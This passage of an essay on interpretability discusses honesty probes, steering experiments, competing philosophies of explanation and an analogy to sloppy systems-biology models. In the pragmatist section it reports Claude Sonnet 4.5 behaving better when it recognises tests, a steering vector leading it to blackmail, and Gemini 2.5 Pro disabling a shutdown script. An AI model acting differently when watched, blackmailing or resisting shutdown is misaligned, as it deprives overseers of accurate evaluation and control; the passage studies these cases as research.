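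The second new dataset helps to separate literal truth from honesty towards the user. Its prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as a lie. A probe that tracked only literal truth would rank nearly every pair the wrong way round and score close to 0, while one that tracked honesty in this sense would score close to 1. The observed score was 0.55, which fits neither. When Ying and colleagues instead trained a probe on this dataset and tested it on ordinary statements, it scored 0.28, so it had partly learned the reverse of literal truth.

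Other rival explanations are less obvious. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest examples are also more formal, a feature that matches "honesty" will match "formality" just as well. Distinguishing the two requires a second set of examples in which honesty and formality vary separately.

Finally, Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what a model does. They used a smaller Llama model and 1,024 factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Then they added a direction to the activations and measured the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Directions specific to one dataset changed it by +0.05 on average, which raised the ratio by about 5%. The general direction, which predicted honesty most widely, changed it by −0.07, which lowered the ratio by about 7%.

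Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones influence the output. They also note that the questions were purely factual, which disadvantages a direction that partly reflects sycophancy. Effects this small would be more convincing if compared with those of random directions of the same length. The test also measures whether the model favours correct answers, but a model can be honest and mistaken. A score of 0.9 from such a probe is therefore a useful prediction for familiar kinds of statement, but not yet a reading of the model's own honesty variable, if it has one.

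### Realists and the algorithm in the network

Realists would consider that incomplete, because they hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should recover it. On this view, an explanation can predict every output and still be wrong if it describes a different algorithm.

The most serious objection is that there may be no single algorithm to recover. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe different underlying quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. Physicists use both and don't need an experiment to choose between them.

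A realist can answer that rival explanations of a network usually don't agree on every experiment. In the network with A and B, setting A to 1 distinguished between circuits that had passed the same removal test. Méloux and colleagues also point out that interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) only partly implements causal abstraction, the theory behind it, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. Many explanations of the tiny XOR network may have passed because the tests were too easy.

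This is a good answer, but it means that realists need identifiability most. When two explanations fit, either can be used to predict the outputs, but a claim that the network runs one algorithm and not the other needs evidence against the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore calls identifiability the empirical precondition for realist claims.

Joshi and colleagues defend the more modest claim that we can know the structure that all equivalent explanations share. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same points with different numbers, but the distances between the points are the same. For the probe on two always-equal activations, this means treating w1 + w2 as real and w1 as a choice of description. How much structure we can know depends on the available experiments. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised. A realist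 would correctly add that the filings differ whether or not anyone tests them, but nobody can tell them apart without a magnet.

### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

Scientists usually choose between hypotheses before ruling out all but one, preferring those that are simpler, explain more or fit better with what they already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts the approach. In its framework, these criteria either limit which explanations are admissible or give some of them a higher prior probability.

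Criteria such as simplicity can leave a tie or favour the wrong explanation, and simplicity did both with A and B. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Simplicity can also depend on the coordinates, as with the probe h1·h2. People's preference for a single coherent story may have more to do with psychology than with networks. Méloux and colleagues cite research on "cognitive closure", the desire for a definite conclusion.

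Scope matters as well as simplicity. The circuit with both A and B isn't the smallest, but it correctly predicts the results of more experiments, and those extra results are then the main reason to prefer it. When no available experiment can separate the candidates, it is sensible to work with the simplest one, as long as the researcher reports that the choice was a preference.

### Pragmatists and the problem of transfer

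Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control a model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for a goal for future ones. The team thinks even ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by its results on these tasks.

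Its main example is work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

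Success on a proxy task may not transfer to the real goal. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good proxy result is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. This is an identifiability requirement, even if pragmatists don't use that term.

Google DeepMind reports that several steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't make it resort to blackmail, as another vector had. Because vectors that were equivalent on the first measure differed on the second, it is hard to know whether 8% is the rate the model would show in real use or partly a side effect of the chosen vector. The team lists ruling out side effects as a core difficulty.

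Pragmatists can reasonably respond by testing more widely. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It recommends regularly asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal and testing on other distributions. The team had expected probes built on SAE features to generalise better than ordinary probes. Its tests showed that they mostly didn't, which is partly why it gave SAEs a lower priority.

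The team has also tested a rival explanation without looking inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks, which could look like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, which would be unexpected if it had a strong drive for self-preservation.

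But researchers can test only on distributions they think of. Joshi and colleagues' framework can help them identify which assumption to check. For example, if honesty and formality always vary together in the training data, a probe may fail when they no longer do. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their framework can predict failures, so pragmatists have good reason not to wait for it. Pragmatists also need null controls, since a method that does well on a useful task may do equally well with a random network.

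### Good predictions from poorly known parameters

Systems biology offers a precedent for focusing on predictions. Researchers built a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors and fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit determined none of the parameters to within a factor of 50. Yet the model tightly predicted how active a protein called ERK would be if one branch of the pathway were blocked, and later experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions.

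In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 17 published models. They calculated how much each model's behaviour changed when they varied its parameters in different combinations. A few "stiff" combinations changed the behaviour a lot, while many "sloppy" ones hardly changed it. In all but one of the models, the region of good fits was more than 1,000 times as long in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. For the two nearly equal activations, the ratio is only about 20.

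More data of the same kind didn't help much. Even with 100 simulated data points per parameter, most of the models had many parameters with an uncertainty above 100%. A 2014 review, *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology*, discusses open questions and possible misconceptions about sloppiness, and Jagadeesan, Raman and Tangirala (2023), in *Sloppiness*, say critical questions remain unanswered. So it would be unwise to assume every model behaves this way.

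Measuring the parameters one by one would have been difficult. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that, for the ERK prediction, biologists would have to measure all 24 relevant parameters to within 25%. If they left out any one of about 18 of these and could only guess its value to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless.

The values from a fit work only as a set. For example, probes with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit perfectly when the two activations are always equal, but combining the first probe's first weight with the second probe's second weight gives (2, 2), which doubles every prediction.

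The comparison with networks therefore holds for readouts on ordinary inputs, which can be precise even when the weights are not. Gutenkunst and colleagues insist on calculating each prediction's uncertainty over all the parameter sets that fit, because they consider a prediction from the single best fit of little value. They also acknowledge that a wrong model can fit well, for example when one pathway in the model accounts for the effects of two parallel pathways in the cell. A circuit that contains only A is wrong in the same way if the network uses both A and B.

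Neural networks are easier to experiment on than living cells. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that sloppiness disappears if experiments separate the parts of a system and measure each parameter individually. Measuring even one parameter to within 25% would be challenging in a living cell, but anyone with a copy of a neural network can set any activation to any value. Interpretability researchers therefore have less excuse for leaving a question open when a different experiment would settle it.

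Full access doesn't answer every question, though. A reaction in a cell has a rate whether or not anyone fits a model to it, but the weights of an honesty probe exist only in the probe. Setting h2 to zero shows how the later layers respond to h2, but it doesn't change whether the original statement was true, so it can't show what weight the probe should give h2.

White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) show in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that adding complementary experiments can also make a model stop fitting, because details it left out begin to matter. Similarly, an intervention can activate a dormant component of a network, and an explanation that is right about ordinary text could then fail the test. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand which interventions an explanation must hold under.
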